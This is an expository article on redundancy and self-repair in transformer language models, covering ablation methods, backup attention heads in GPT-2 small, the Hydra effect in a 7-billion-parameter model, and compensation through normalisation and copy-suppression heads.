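# Redundancy and self-repair inside language models

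## What redundancy means inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Redundancy means, loosely, that the model has more than one way to produce the same output, so removing a part does less harm than the part's contribution would suggest. Self-repair is closely related. When researchers switch off one part of a trained model, later parts often change their output and make up for some of the loss.

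Both findings come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. They complicate the field's main method, which is to remove a part and see what breaks. They also bear on whether a trained model performs a task using something like a single procedure or many overlapping rules of thumb. Redundancy may be evidence for overlapping rules, depending on what is redundant, and researchers use the word for at least five different things.

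### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

The models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every component reads from and adds to. A component is any part of the network that researchers can intervene on by itself. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions, for example by copying an earlier name to the end of the sentence. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of many simple units called neurons and work on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and the subject of much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

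McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer l as

zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where z is the residual stream, a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP layer. After the last layer the model normalises z, dividing it by a measure of its own size, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. This yields one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, the scores the model gives possible next tokens before a function named softmax turns scores into probabilities.

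Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final logits are also a sum, with one term for each component that wrote to the last position. This is exact only while the normalisation factor stays fixed, but it lets researchers say, for example, that a head adds two logits to the right answer. It also makes redundancy easy, because nothing in the architecture stops two heads from adding the same thing.

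### Ablation, and two ways to measure its effect

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative to see what changes. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input.

The result of ablating a head can depend on what the experimenters put in its place, so a finding that ablation "changed nothing" applies only to the replacement used. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a rough constant. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences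 with three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name is due but removes the information about which name. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer values from another input, arguing that zeros and averages both push the network into states it would never reach by itself. Yet on two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, their search method recovered the correct structure with zeros and did poorly with values from other inputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, report no consensus on best practice.

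It is also relative to what they let the rest of the model do. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when later components are free to react. The direct effect is the change when the experimenters hold every later component at its original value, so that only the ablated component's own contribution goes missing. If Y is the logit of the model's preferred token, x the component's normal output and x′ the replacement:

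total effect = Y(x′, later components recomputed) − Y(x)

direct effect = Y(x′, later components held fixed) − Y(x)

Suppose ablating a head has a direct effect of −2 logits but a total effect of −0.6. Changes in later components have made up 1.4 of the 2 logits, so self-repair has offset 70 per cent of the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found about the same proportion in the middle layers of a model with 7 billion parameters.

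Ablating a component can have a small total effect for two different reasons, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a one-line model, y = x + f, where x is the component's output, normally u, and f is the output of a later component. If f = −x, the later component cancels x whatever its value, so y is always zero and ablating x makes no difference. If instead f is zero while x is intact and becomes u once x is ablated, y is always u. In both cases the direct effect of ablating x is −u and the total effect is zero. The first kind of later component is a counterweight, whose opposition to another component's signal shrinks when that signal disappears. The second kind is a backup. Examining the later component in the intact model distinguishes the two, because only a counterweight contributes to the output there.

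Researchers usually look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and run what remains. The circuit is faithful if it still reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues also asked for completeness, meaning that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. Their circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, with 26 attention heads, did better on faithfulness than on the hardest tests of completeness. Redundancy is a large part of why a circuit can be faithful without being complete.

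### Two heads that each output 1

If two heads, a and b, each output 1 when intact and 0 when ablated, the measured effect of an ablation depends entirely on how the next component combines their outputs.

| How the outputs combine | Both intact | One ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER: a + b | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AND: a × b | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the OR pair, ablating either head alone changes nothing, but ablating both destroys the result. An experimenter who tests heads one at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters. With the AND pair, ablating either head destroys the result, so each appears to be responsible for all of it. The separate effects sum to the joint effect only for the ADDER pair.

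One can measure redundancy between two heads by taking the damage from ablating both and subtracting the damage from ablating each alone. A positive result indicates redundancy. The OR pair gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, the ADDER pair 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and the AND pair 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the same subtraction to define interactions between components, and extend it to larger sets. They found that removing the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

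The experiment can also start from a run on a corrupted input, where both heads are off, and restore one component to its normal value, rather than corrupting one component in a normal run. Restoring either head of the OR pair fully recovers the result. Restoring one head of the AND pair has no effect, because the other is still off. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe corrupting as a test of which components are necessary for the behaviour, and restoring as a test of which are sufficient to recover it. They warn that the two tests are not symmetric. A restored component's value also includes the effects of everything upstream of it, so a single late neuron can look sufficient when it depends on half a dozen earlier parts.

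In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues used this asymmetry to sort the connections in a real model. Most automatic searches for circuits work by corruption. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, for example, starts at the output and works back, cutting one connection at a time and leaving it cut if the output barely changes. If the search cuts a first in the OR pair, the output doesn't change, so it discards a for good. Cutting b then makes the output collapse, so it keeps b. If it had started with b, it would have kept a. Either way, the circuit it returns is faithful but contains only half of the mechanism, and the order of the search determines which half. Faster methods that use gradients to estimate each connection's importance, with all the other connections left in place, find neither half.

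So Chen and colleagues ran each search in both directions. They labeled a connection AND if only corruption found it, OR if only restoration found it, and ADDER if both did. They then checked the labels on GPT-2 small with the name-completion task. They cut one or both of a pair of connections into the same component and measured that component's remaining effect on the output in KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Cutting either connection reduced the effect from 0.28 to 0.27 for OR pairs, from 0.50 to between 0.02 and 0.04 for AND pairs, and from 0.65 to between 0.32 and 0.36 for ADDER pairs. Cutting both reduced it to zero for all three types. These results are close to the three rows of the toy table.

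This method can't reliably measure how common each type of connection is. It sorts connections correctly only if the two searches return about the same number of them; otherwise it mislabels ADDER connections. The proportions of the three types also vary a good deal with the search algorithm, and the scheme has no category for less tidy relationships, such as two inputs that cancel when both are present. It seems more certain that OR pairs exist in a real model and that one-at-a-time corruption inherently misses them.

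Because of softmax, whether two heads look additive or redundant can also depend on whether their effect is measured in logits or probabilities. For example, if there are only two candidate tokens and two heads each add 5 to the right token's logit, the heads are an ADDER pair in logits. In probabilities, one head alone gives the right token 99.3 per cent and both together give it 99.995 per cent, so ablating either appears to do almost nothing. Partly for this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the difference between two logits as the default measure.

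### Five things that share a name

The simplest kind of redundancy is exact duplication, where two parts do the same computation on the same input. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a small model forced to learn a copying task twice, once in each of two attention blocks, with a final softmax acting as an OR gate. The paper uses this model to test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. If removing a piece hurts performance much more in the circuit the method extracts than in the full model, the full model must hold a duplicate that the circuit lacks. The method missed many duplicates in the toy model. On real code-related tasks, one extraction appeared complete, while preliminary evidence suggested that another was missing copies.

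Unlike the OR pair, a backup acts only after damage. In the two-head toy, let b output 1 − a and let the result be a + b. In the intact model, b outputs 0. If a is ablated, b rises to 1 and the result stays at 1, but if both are ablated, the result falls to 0. Ablating whole components therefore gives the same results for this pair as for the OR pair. Measuring the direct effect of a distinguishes them. When a's contribution is removed and b is held at its original value, the backup pair's result drops to 0, while the OR pair's result, min(1, a + b), stays at 1. Attention heads that behave like b are called backup heads, and McGrath and colleagues call the wider pattern the "Hydra effect". Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing. The only way to find such a backup is to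 remove the main component and then measure again.

Parallel routes, by contrast, are all active in the undamaged model. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from philosophy in which two children throw rocks at the same bottle. If both rocks hit at once, and either would have broken the bottle, the breakage is overdetermined. If one rock arrives first and the other would have broken the bottle a moment later, the case is preemption, which is how he classifies backup heads. Mueller thought that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect are more often additive, each with a measurable share. The OR pairs in GPT-2 small are some evidence that overdetermination does occur, though only in a small model. Chen and colleagues cut connections but left the sending components intact, so a backup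 that responds to the absence of a sender should have stayed inactive. For the effect to survive, the other connection must already have been carrying enough to produce it. The same experiments still support Mueller's general point about additive causes, because the ADDER connections contributed most to the output.

Whole circuits can also be redundant. Two searches may return different sets of components that do the job equally well, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that discovery algorithms can draw from a family of circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. The search that kept either a or b shows that interchangeable circuits need not be separate mechanisms inside the model. Not every behaviour has a spare circuit. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers studied how models represent whether a noun refers to something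 living. They removed the circuit they had found, ran the same search on what was left, and found no strong compact replacement, though they could not rule out one spread thinly over many more connections.

The last kind of evidence comes from pruning, the permanent removal of weights, heads or layers from a trained network. Mueller cites the success of pruning as a sign that redundancy is common. Pruning is weaker evidence than the other kinds, because a weight can be removable without being duplicated elsewhere. The weight may never have done anything, or the tests after pruning may not have depended on it.

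### One algorithm or many heuristics

A heuristic is a rule that gives a right or helpful result on a limited class of inputs. A unified algorithm is one procedure that covers the whole range of a task using the same intermediate quantities. For the name-completion task, Wang and colleagues describe a procedure with three steps: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. This unified algorithm works whichever name comes first. "Output the first name in the sentence" is a heuristic for the same task. It correctly gives "Mary" for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but fails if the sentence opens with "When John and Mary".

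Redundancy seems to favour the view that a model uses many heuristics, because rules with limited coverage have to overlap to cover a task between them. Where two rules overlap, removing one leaves the other to supply the answer. Mueller gives a hypothetical case in which one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a component that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, the two neurons have nearly the same effect and look redundant, although they respond to different things. The ensemble picture also has a precedent in earlier work, cited by McGrath and colleagues, which concluded that image classifiers with a residual stream behave like collections of shallower networks.

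But the toy model that learned to copy twice also produces the OR pattern, and it contains the same rule in two places rather than rival rules. In the name-completion circuit, a less artificial example, three main name-copying heads and their backups all carry out the last step of one three-step procedure. When Chen and colleagues matched their OR connections to the known roles of heads in that circuit, the OR connections into a given component almost always came from heads with the same role, while AND connections came from heads with different roles. In this task, at least, the redundancy looks more like several copies of one step than several methods.

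An ablation table shows how many parts of a model can produce a result, but not whether those parts compute the same thing. Evidence for that comes from checking whether the parts fail on different inputs, and whether an internal value from one input's run can replace the corresponding value in another's, which is called an interchange intervention. The question is then whether the redundancy in language models, once sorted by kind, is evidence for an ensemble of heuristics over a single algorithm, or would be expected in either case.

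## What happens when attention heads are removed

Wang and colleagues found backup heads by accident while checking that their circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences was complete. They call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. "Mary" is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and "John" is the subject, whose name appears twice. They generated sentences from 15 templates, drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and varied whether the correct name came first or second.

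GPT-2 small was scored by its answer margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them.

### Name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to find the heads that write the answer. They measured the direct effect of one head at a time by replacing its output at the end of the sentence with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Only a few heads near the end of the network made much difference. Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the margin. Replacing 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so those two heads normally lower the right name's score.

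Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name movers. From the end of the sentence, they place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked the copying by calculating what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in a similar way but lower their scores, so they are called negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later found that 10.7 does much the same on text in general, lowering the score of a word that earlier layers predict and that has appeared before.

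At most steps of the circuit, several heads did the same job, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The margin fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated their search in the damaged model, heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers opposed the right name less, and one of them, head 10.7, now supported it.

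They labelled eight of the new contributors backup name movers, choosing the heads that belonged to no other group in the circuit and whose effect exceeded 2 per cent, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the wrong name. These eight heads are the only documented list of backups that researchers can use to test a method for finding them.

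A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads was more faithful than the 26-head one, with a margin within 0.1 logits of the full model's, compared with a difference of 0.46 for the larger circuit. The simple circuit's gaps showed only when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from it and from the full model, which kept much more of its margin. For the 26-head circuit, a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the model's margins up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87 per cent of the original margin.

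### Where the replacement logits come from

Gong and colleagues repeated the removal in 2026 and broke the result down by source. They used one sentence template and replaced the heads' outputs with zeros rather than averages, so their figures differ somewhat from the 2022 ones. The intact model's margin was 2.57, and removing the three name movers cut it by only 0.28. The direct contributions to the margin changed much more.

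| Contribution to the answer margin | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model, including MLP layers | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers had supplied nearly the whole margin. After they were removed, the eight backups contributed 1.11 logits more, and the other 133 heads together contributed 1.16 more, so about half of the compensation from attention heads came from outside the documented backups. Some of that is weakened opposition, since the 133 include the two negative name movers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further, reporting that the seven heads that fit its account of compensation on this task are all counterweights. The split looks similar in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the same model. When ten heads that retrieve earlier text are ablated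 there, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair to a backup response and the rest to weakened suppression and normalisation.

The backups contribute more after damage, but that alone does not prove they are responsible for the repair. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57 logits, which is good evidence that the response matters. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 logits that the backups had added, probably because other components compensated for part of this second loss too.

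The backups also responded more strongly as more name movers were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then all three, the size of the backups' output rose to 1.03, 1.08 and 1.15 times its normal value, while the output of randomly chosen heads hardly changed. Scaling the name movers down gradually had the same effect, with no sign of a switch that turns the backups on only when the name movers are entirely gone. In the intact model, head 10.6, one of the eight backups, already places 0.29 of its attention on the right name and contributes 0.07 directly to the margin. Its direct contribution rises to 0.21 after the name movers are removed.

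Removing the eight backups alone cut the margin by 0.30, about as much as removing the name movers alone. Removing all eleven heads cut it by 1.30. This resembles the OR pair in the toy table, except that about half of the margin remained with both groups removed. Either the list of backups is incomplete, or the remaining heads and MLP layers favour the right name in other ways. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

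### Whole layers in a larger model

Wang and colleagues had studied one small model on one task, and asked whether the effect existed elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found it in a model about 60 times larger, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. It followed the design of Chinchilla, one of DeepMind's language models. They were trying to automate ablation studies, and noticed the compensation when they looked at how the network changed under repeated ablations.

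Their prompts came from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. A typical prompt names Honus Wagner, a baseball player, and has the model fill in the sport he plays. Across 1,209 prompts, they measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest. They applied resample ablation to whole attention layers rather than single heads, and averaged over 15 replacements because the result varied a good deal between them.

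The Hydra Effect (McGrath et al., 2023) found that, on most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. McGrath et al. had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away whatever it adds to the logits and should also disrupt any later layers that rely on its output. Except in the late layers, the two effects were also poorly correlated, so a layer's contribution in the intact model was a poor guide to how much its removal would hurt.

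To find out why, they measured every later layer's direct contribution before and after each ablation. In their illustrative examples, including one where they ablated layer 18, a single later attention layer, layer 20, promoted the correct token much more after the ablation. Other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLP layers had been suppressing the promoted token, and they suppressed it less once the layer promoting it was ablated.

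McGrath and colleagues called this evidence "largely anecdotal" and went on to measure all the layers on all the prompts. For each ablation they added up the changes in the direct contributions of later layers:

compensation = Σ (contribution after ablation − contribution before ablation)

where the sum runs over every attention and MLP layer after the ablated one. They then compared this total with the direct effect of the ablated layer. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because early layers mostly supply material for later ones. Ablating the last layers had little except a direct effect, because hardly anything comes after them to respond. In between, compensation rose almost in proportion to the direct effect. The relationship was tightest at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92 per cent of the variance.

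Past layer 13 the slope of that line was always less than one, so the repair made up for only part of the loss, even in the middle layers, where it was strongest. The repair was still large enough to distort a ranking of layers by ablation. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the more important components are more likely to be robust to removal, which is roughly the reverse of the assumption behind ablation studies.

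The name "Hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, describes only some of this compensation. At earlier layers, much of the response came from changes in attention. By layer 22 the MLP layers mattered more, and at layer 23 they produced almost all of it. Compensation was most predictable at a depth where very little of it came from one attention layer taking over from another, and most came from MLP layers reducing their opposition. The overall repair of about 70 per cent in the middle layers includes both effects, so it isn't the share that backups restored.

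McGrath and colleagues also could not tell what the responding attention layer was replacing. Layer 20 might only have restored the missing logits, or it might also have restored information that other layers needed. They noted that distinguishing these possibilities would require experiments with several ablations at once. Because they worked with whole layers, they could not tell whether one head or many had responded, or whether the same heads would respond on other prompts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair at the level of single heads on ordinary text and found it in many later layers of several models, though the amount varied from head to head.

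### Why training without dropout matters

Wang and colleagues had guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. A network trained this way would plausibly learn to work with parts missing, and backup heads would then simply result from how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

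DeepMind trained the 7-billion-parameter model without dropout or the related technique of skipping whole layers at random, and the model still repaired itself. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may have strengthened the effect in GPT-2. This matters because developers now generally leave dropout out of large language models, as *Drop Dropout on Single Epoch Language Model Pretraining* notes. If dropout fully explained self-repair, the effect would mostly be limited to older models. *Copy Suppression* reports that heads like 10.7 also occur in models trained without dropout.

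Ruling out dropout as the general cause made self-repair harder to explain. Nobody ablates a model's layers in ordinary use, so a spare layer appears to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggested, as a conjecture, that training itself might sometimes break components, which would reward a network for working without them.

### Searching for heads that matter only after damage

In July 2026 Gong and colleagues turned the procedure that had revealed the backup heads into a general method called conditional co-ablation. It starts from a set of known primary heads and scores every other head by how much its ablation effect grows once the primary heads are removed.

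Let S be the primary set and u any other head. Write z for the intact model's logits and z(X) for the logits after removing X. The method computes two effects for each head:

d(u) = z − z(u)

d(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u)

Here d(u) is what removing u does to the intact model, and d(u | S) is what removing u does to a model that has already lost S. Each is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary, so the method needs a single number for its size. It uses

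size(d) = Σᵢ pᵢ (dᵢ − m)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and m is the average of the changes weighted by those probabilities. This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. If an ablation raises every logit by the same amount, its size is zero, as it should be, because softmax would give the same probabilities as before. The score is then

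score(u) = size(d(u | S)) − size(d(u))

averaged over the prompts. A head that matters a great deal both before and after the removal gets a low score, and so does a head that never matters. A head that matters only after the removal gets a high one. The method doesn't need to know the right answer to any prompt, and for the 141 heads left in GPT-2 small once the three name movers are set aside, it takes 283 passes over the prompts in addition to the intact run.

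Their proof that a backup can look like an irrelevant head uses a small constructed example. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone. A backup head has activation b and an irrelevant head has activation n, both normally 1 and both 0 when ablated. The model's logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where w is the push towards the right answer and z_base is everything else. The irrelevant head's activation, n, appears nowhere in the formula. With the primary heads present, q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, and ablating either head changes nothing. A small change to either activation also changes nothing, so gradients cannot separate the two heads. Once the primary heads are gone, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. Ablating the backup now removes w entirely, while ablating the irrelevant head still does nothing.

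Any score that uses only a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model must therefore rate the two heads equally. The proof does not cover measurements that compare heads with one another. It also concerns a perfectly hidden backup, whereas the eight heads in GPT-2 small contribute 0.57 logits even in the intact model. Only experiments can show to what extent ordinary methods miss real backups.

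### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight documented backup heads, using 96 IOI prompts in each of four runs. The recovery score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random ranking would score about 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. AtP* approximates ablation using gradients and includes a correction intended for self-repair.

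| How heads are ranked | Uses the name movers? | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | No | 0.603 |
| AtP* in the intact model | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of each head after the name movers are gone | Yes | 0.758 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers, intact model | Yes | 0.93 |
| AtP* after removal minus AtP* before | Yes | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 |

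In the main result, conditional co-ablation scores 0.941 and AtP* scores 0.665, but conditional co-ablation is given the three name movers in advance, while AtP* in its usual form is not. When AtP* is measured both before and after the removal, the difference between the two measurements scores 0.938. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing the intact model with the damaged one, and the particular formula adds little. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.91 for conditional co-ablation and 0.82 for AtP*, which suggests that the size of the lead also depends on details of the set-up.

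The activity-similarity score is harder to reconcile with the idea that backups can't be detected until something breaks. It measures only whether the size of a head's output rises and falls with that of the name movers in the intact model, yet it identifies the backups almost as well. Backups can therefore have almost no effect on the answer and still be recognisable by their activity. Gong and colleagues reply that similar activity doesn't establish a similar causal role. When they removed the name movers along with the heads this score selected, the result was less like that of removing the documented backups than when they used their own selection.

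Removing the method's own top eight heads along with the name movers did not closely match the effect of removing the documented eight either. The resulting margins differed by 0.99 logits on average, compared with 1.24 for randomly chosen heads. The recovery score of 0.941 also overstates the method's precision, because only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups. The method's top eight include four of them, and its top 20 include six. Some of the apparent mistakes may be real backups that fell below the arbitrary threshold used in 2022, since half of the compensation from attention heads came from heads outside the documented eight.

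The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the eight backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact model alone. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and have weights that copy names, but contribute little to the answer. They found five, three of which were among the original eight. Conditional co-ablation recovered the five with a score of 0.983, while removing heads one at a time scored 0.444, slightly worse than chance.

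A more serious worry was that the method might pick out heads that respond to any damage. To test this, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in how much their removal hurt the task, how much it changed the model's output, and their depth in the network. They used these as the primary set in place of the name movers. On two sets of new prompts, the average recovery scores were 0.397 and 0.405, against 0.944 and 0.934 with the real name movers. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to any equal amount of damage. Holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the main score to 0.983, so rescaling of the residual stream does not explain the recovery either.

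### Eight other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues tested the rest with sequences of random tokens, repeated once. To predict the second copy, a model must find where the current token occurred before and look up what followed it. Attention heads known as induction heads do most of this. In each of eight models, with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set. They then removed these four along with the ten heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest, and compared the damage with that from removing the same four along with ten random heads.

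Removing the selected heads did more damage than removing random ones in all eight models. The ratio ranged from 1.9 in the smallest, Pythia-160M, to 22.5 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and averaged 6.7 across model families. Heads that matter once the main ones are gone evidently also occur in models other than GPT-2 small and in tasks other than name completion.

The result supports the method itself less strongly. AtP*, which measures only the intact model, averaged 6.9 on the same test. In three of the eight models, removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the selected heads. Heads that an intact-model method can find this easily are unlikely to be well-hidden backups. Many may be ordinary induction heads that already share the work before any heads are removed, and the test cannot distinguish these from backups.

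Gong and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts how much repair each head performs. In GPT-2 small, they removed one of four kinds of head, then held each remaining head in turn at the output it had before the removal and measured the further loss. The correlation between this loss and the score was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. The method is much better at picking out the known backups on one task than at ranking all heads by the repair they perform.

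### A capacity to compensate

These experiments show that trained models can often give the same answer after losing the heads that normally produce it. The evidence is causal, since the damage is worse when the backup heads' outputs are held fixed. But all the experiments that show compensation used damaged models, which training never produced. The intact model may make little use of what a head contributes after an ablation.

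The eight backup heads play a minor part in the intact model's computation. They contribute 0.57 logits directly, and removing only them causes a loss of 0.30 logits. After the name movers are removed, the backups add a further 1.11 logits. This increase shows what they can do, but it isn't evidence of what they were doing before. McGrath and colleagues raise the same difficulty about responsibility, asking whether credit for an output belongs only to the layer that produced it or also to the layers that would have compensated for its removal.

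The damaged model can be misleading about how the intact model completes these sentences. In the run without name movers, head 10.7 appears to be among the heads that support the right name, but in the intact model it is one of the two heads that suppress that name most.

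## Why other components compensate

A component can contribute more after an ablation for several unrelated reasons, and self-repair can also occur when no other head or neuron responds. This became clear when Rushing and Nanda moved from name completion and factual prompts to ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, they ablated one attention head at a time in three Pythia models, three sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B. For most of the models, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on.

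The experiments used resample ablation with unrelated text and measured self-repair on the logit of the correct next token. A single head makes a large difference on only a few tokens, so the results are averages over the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

Self-repair in the later layers was incomplete on average, and for a single head it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relationship between what the head normally added and what the model lost without it. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same thing with whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda had hoped the relationship would be clearer for single heads. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

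### Rescaling the residual stream

In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. The attention heads and MLP neurons in each Pythia layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the last layer's heads.

Normalisation can partly compensate for an ablated head even when no other component changes its output. Suppose the residual stream has just two entries, (8, 6), and the first counts towards the right answer. Normalisation divides the stream by its length, √(8² + 6²) = 10, so the first entry becomes 0.8. Now ablate a head that had contributed 2 to the first entry, which leaves (6, 6). If the model still divided by 10, the first entry would become 0.6. But the stream's length is now about 8.49, so the first entry becomes about 0.71, a fall of 0.09 rather than 0.2.

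Rushing and Nanda derive the general rule for a head with nothing after it. If S is the normalisation factor before the ablation and S′ the factor afterwards,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In the example, S/S′ is 1.18. The first term adds 0.14 because rescaling amplifies everything left in the stream. The second subtracts 0.24 because rescaling also amplifies the loss of the head's contribution. Unlike here, the first term is usually larger than the second, since a token's whole logit tends to be much larger than one head's contribution to it.

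This works only if the ablation shortens the stream. It usually does, probably because a head that strongly promotes the right token writes in the same direction as other components. For one head in Pythia-160M, S was larger than S′ on 91 per cent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. Even a ratio of 1.02 widens a 10-logit gap between two tokens by 0.2 logits.

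On the selected tokens, normalisation restored around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. Rushing and Nanda rightly treat this figure as a rough indication. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the average. Normalisation often restores more than the head's whole direct effect, so the figure may partly reflect complete repair on some tokens and very little on others. The figure is also a share of the head's direct effect, though they sometimes describe it as a share of the self-repair.

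Apart from a constant, rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor. If the ablation leaves a wrong token with a higher logit than the right one, rescaling can't reverse their order, but repair by other components can.

### Neurons and heads that oppose less

Rushing and Nanda's second mechanism does involve other components. They traced much of the weakening opposition that McGrath and colleagues had seen in late MLP layers to individual neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a token's logit and such a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call the neuron's subtraction "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure".

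Researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that layer repaired the most. The neuron that repaired the most usually had a negative direct effect that became less negative after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole nearly always supported the right token. In Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, the top neuron alone compensated for a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases.

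The neurons that compensate vary with the prompt. In the Pythia layer, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to self-repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40 per cent of the neurons in a final layer make small changes that mostly cancel out, so strong compensation by a few neurons is only part of what happens there.

Attention heads can be counterweights too, and head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is the best understood. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al.) describes how it processes a phrase such as "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

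They checked this account against the head's weights. For 85 per cent of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 96 per cent, when the model predicts a token, the head attends most strongly to that token. They then removed everything the head does except these two behaviours, which accounted for 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's output on web text.

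Copy suppression leads to self-repair because a head that suppresses a predicted word has nothing to suppress once an earlier component stops predicting it. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers in layer 9 on the IOI task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation from later heads.

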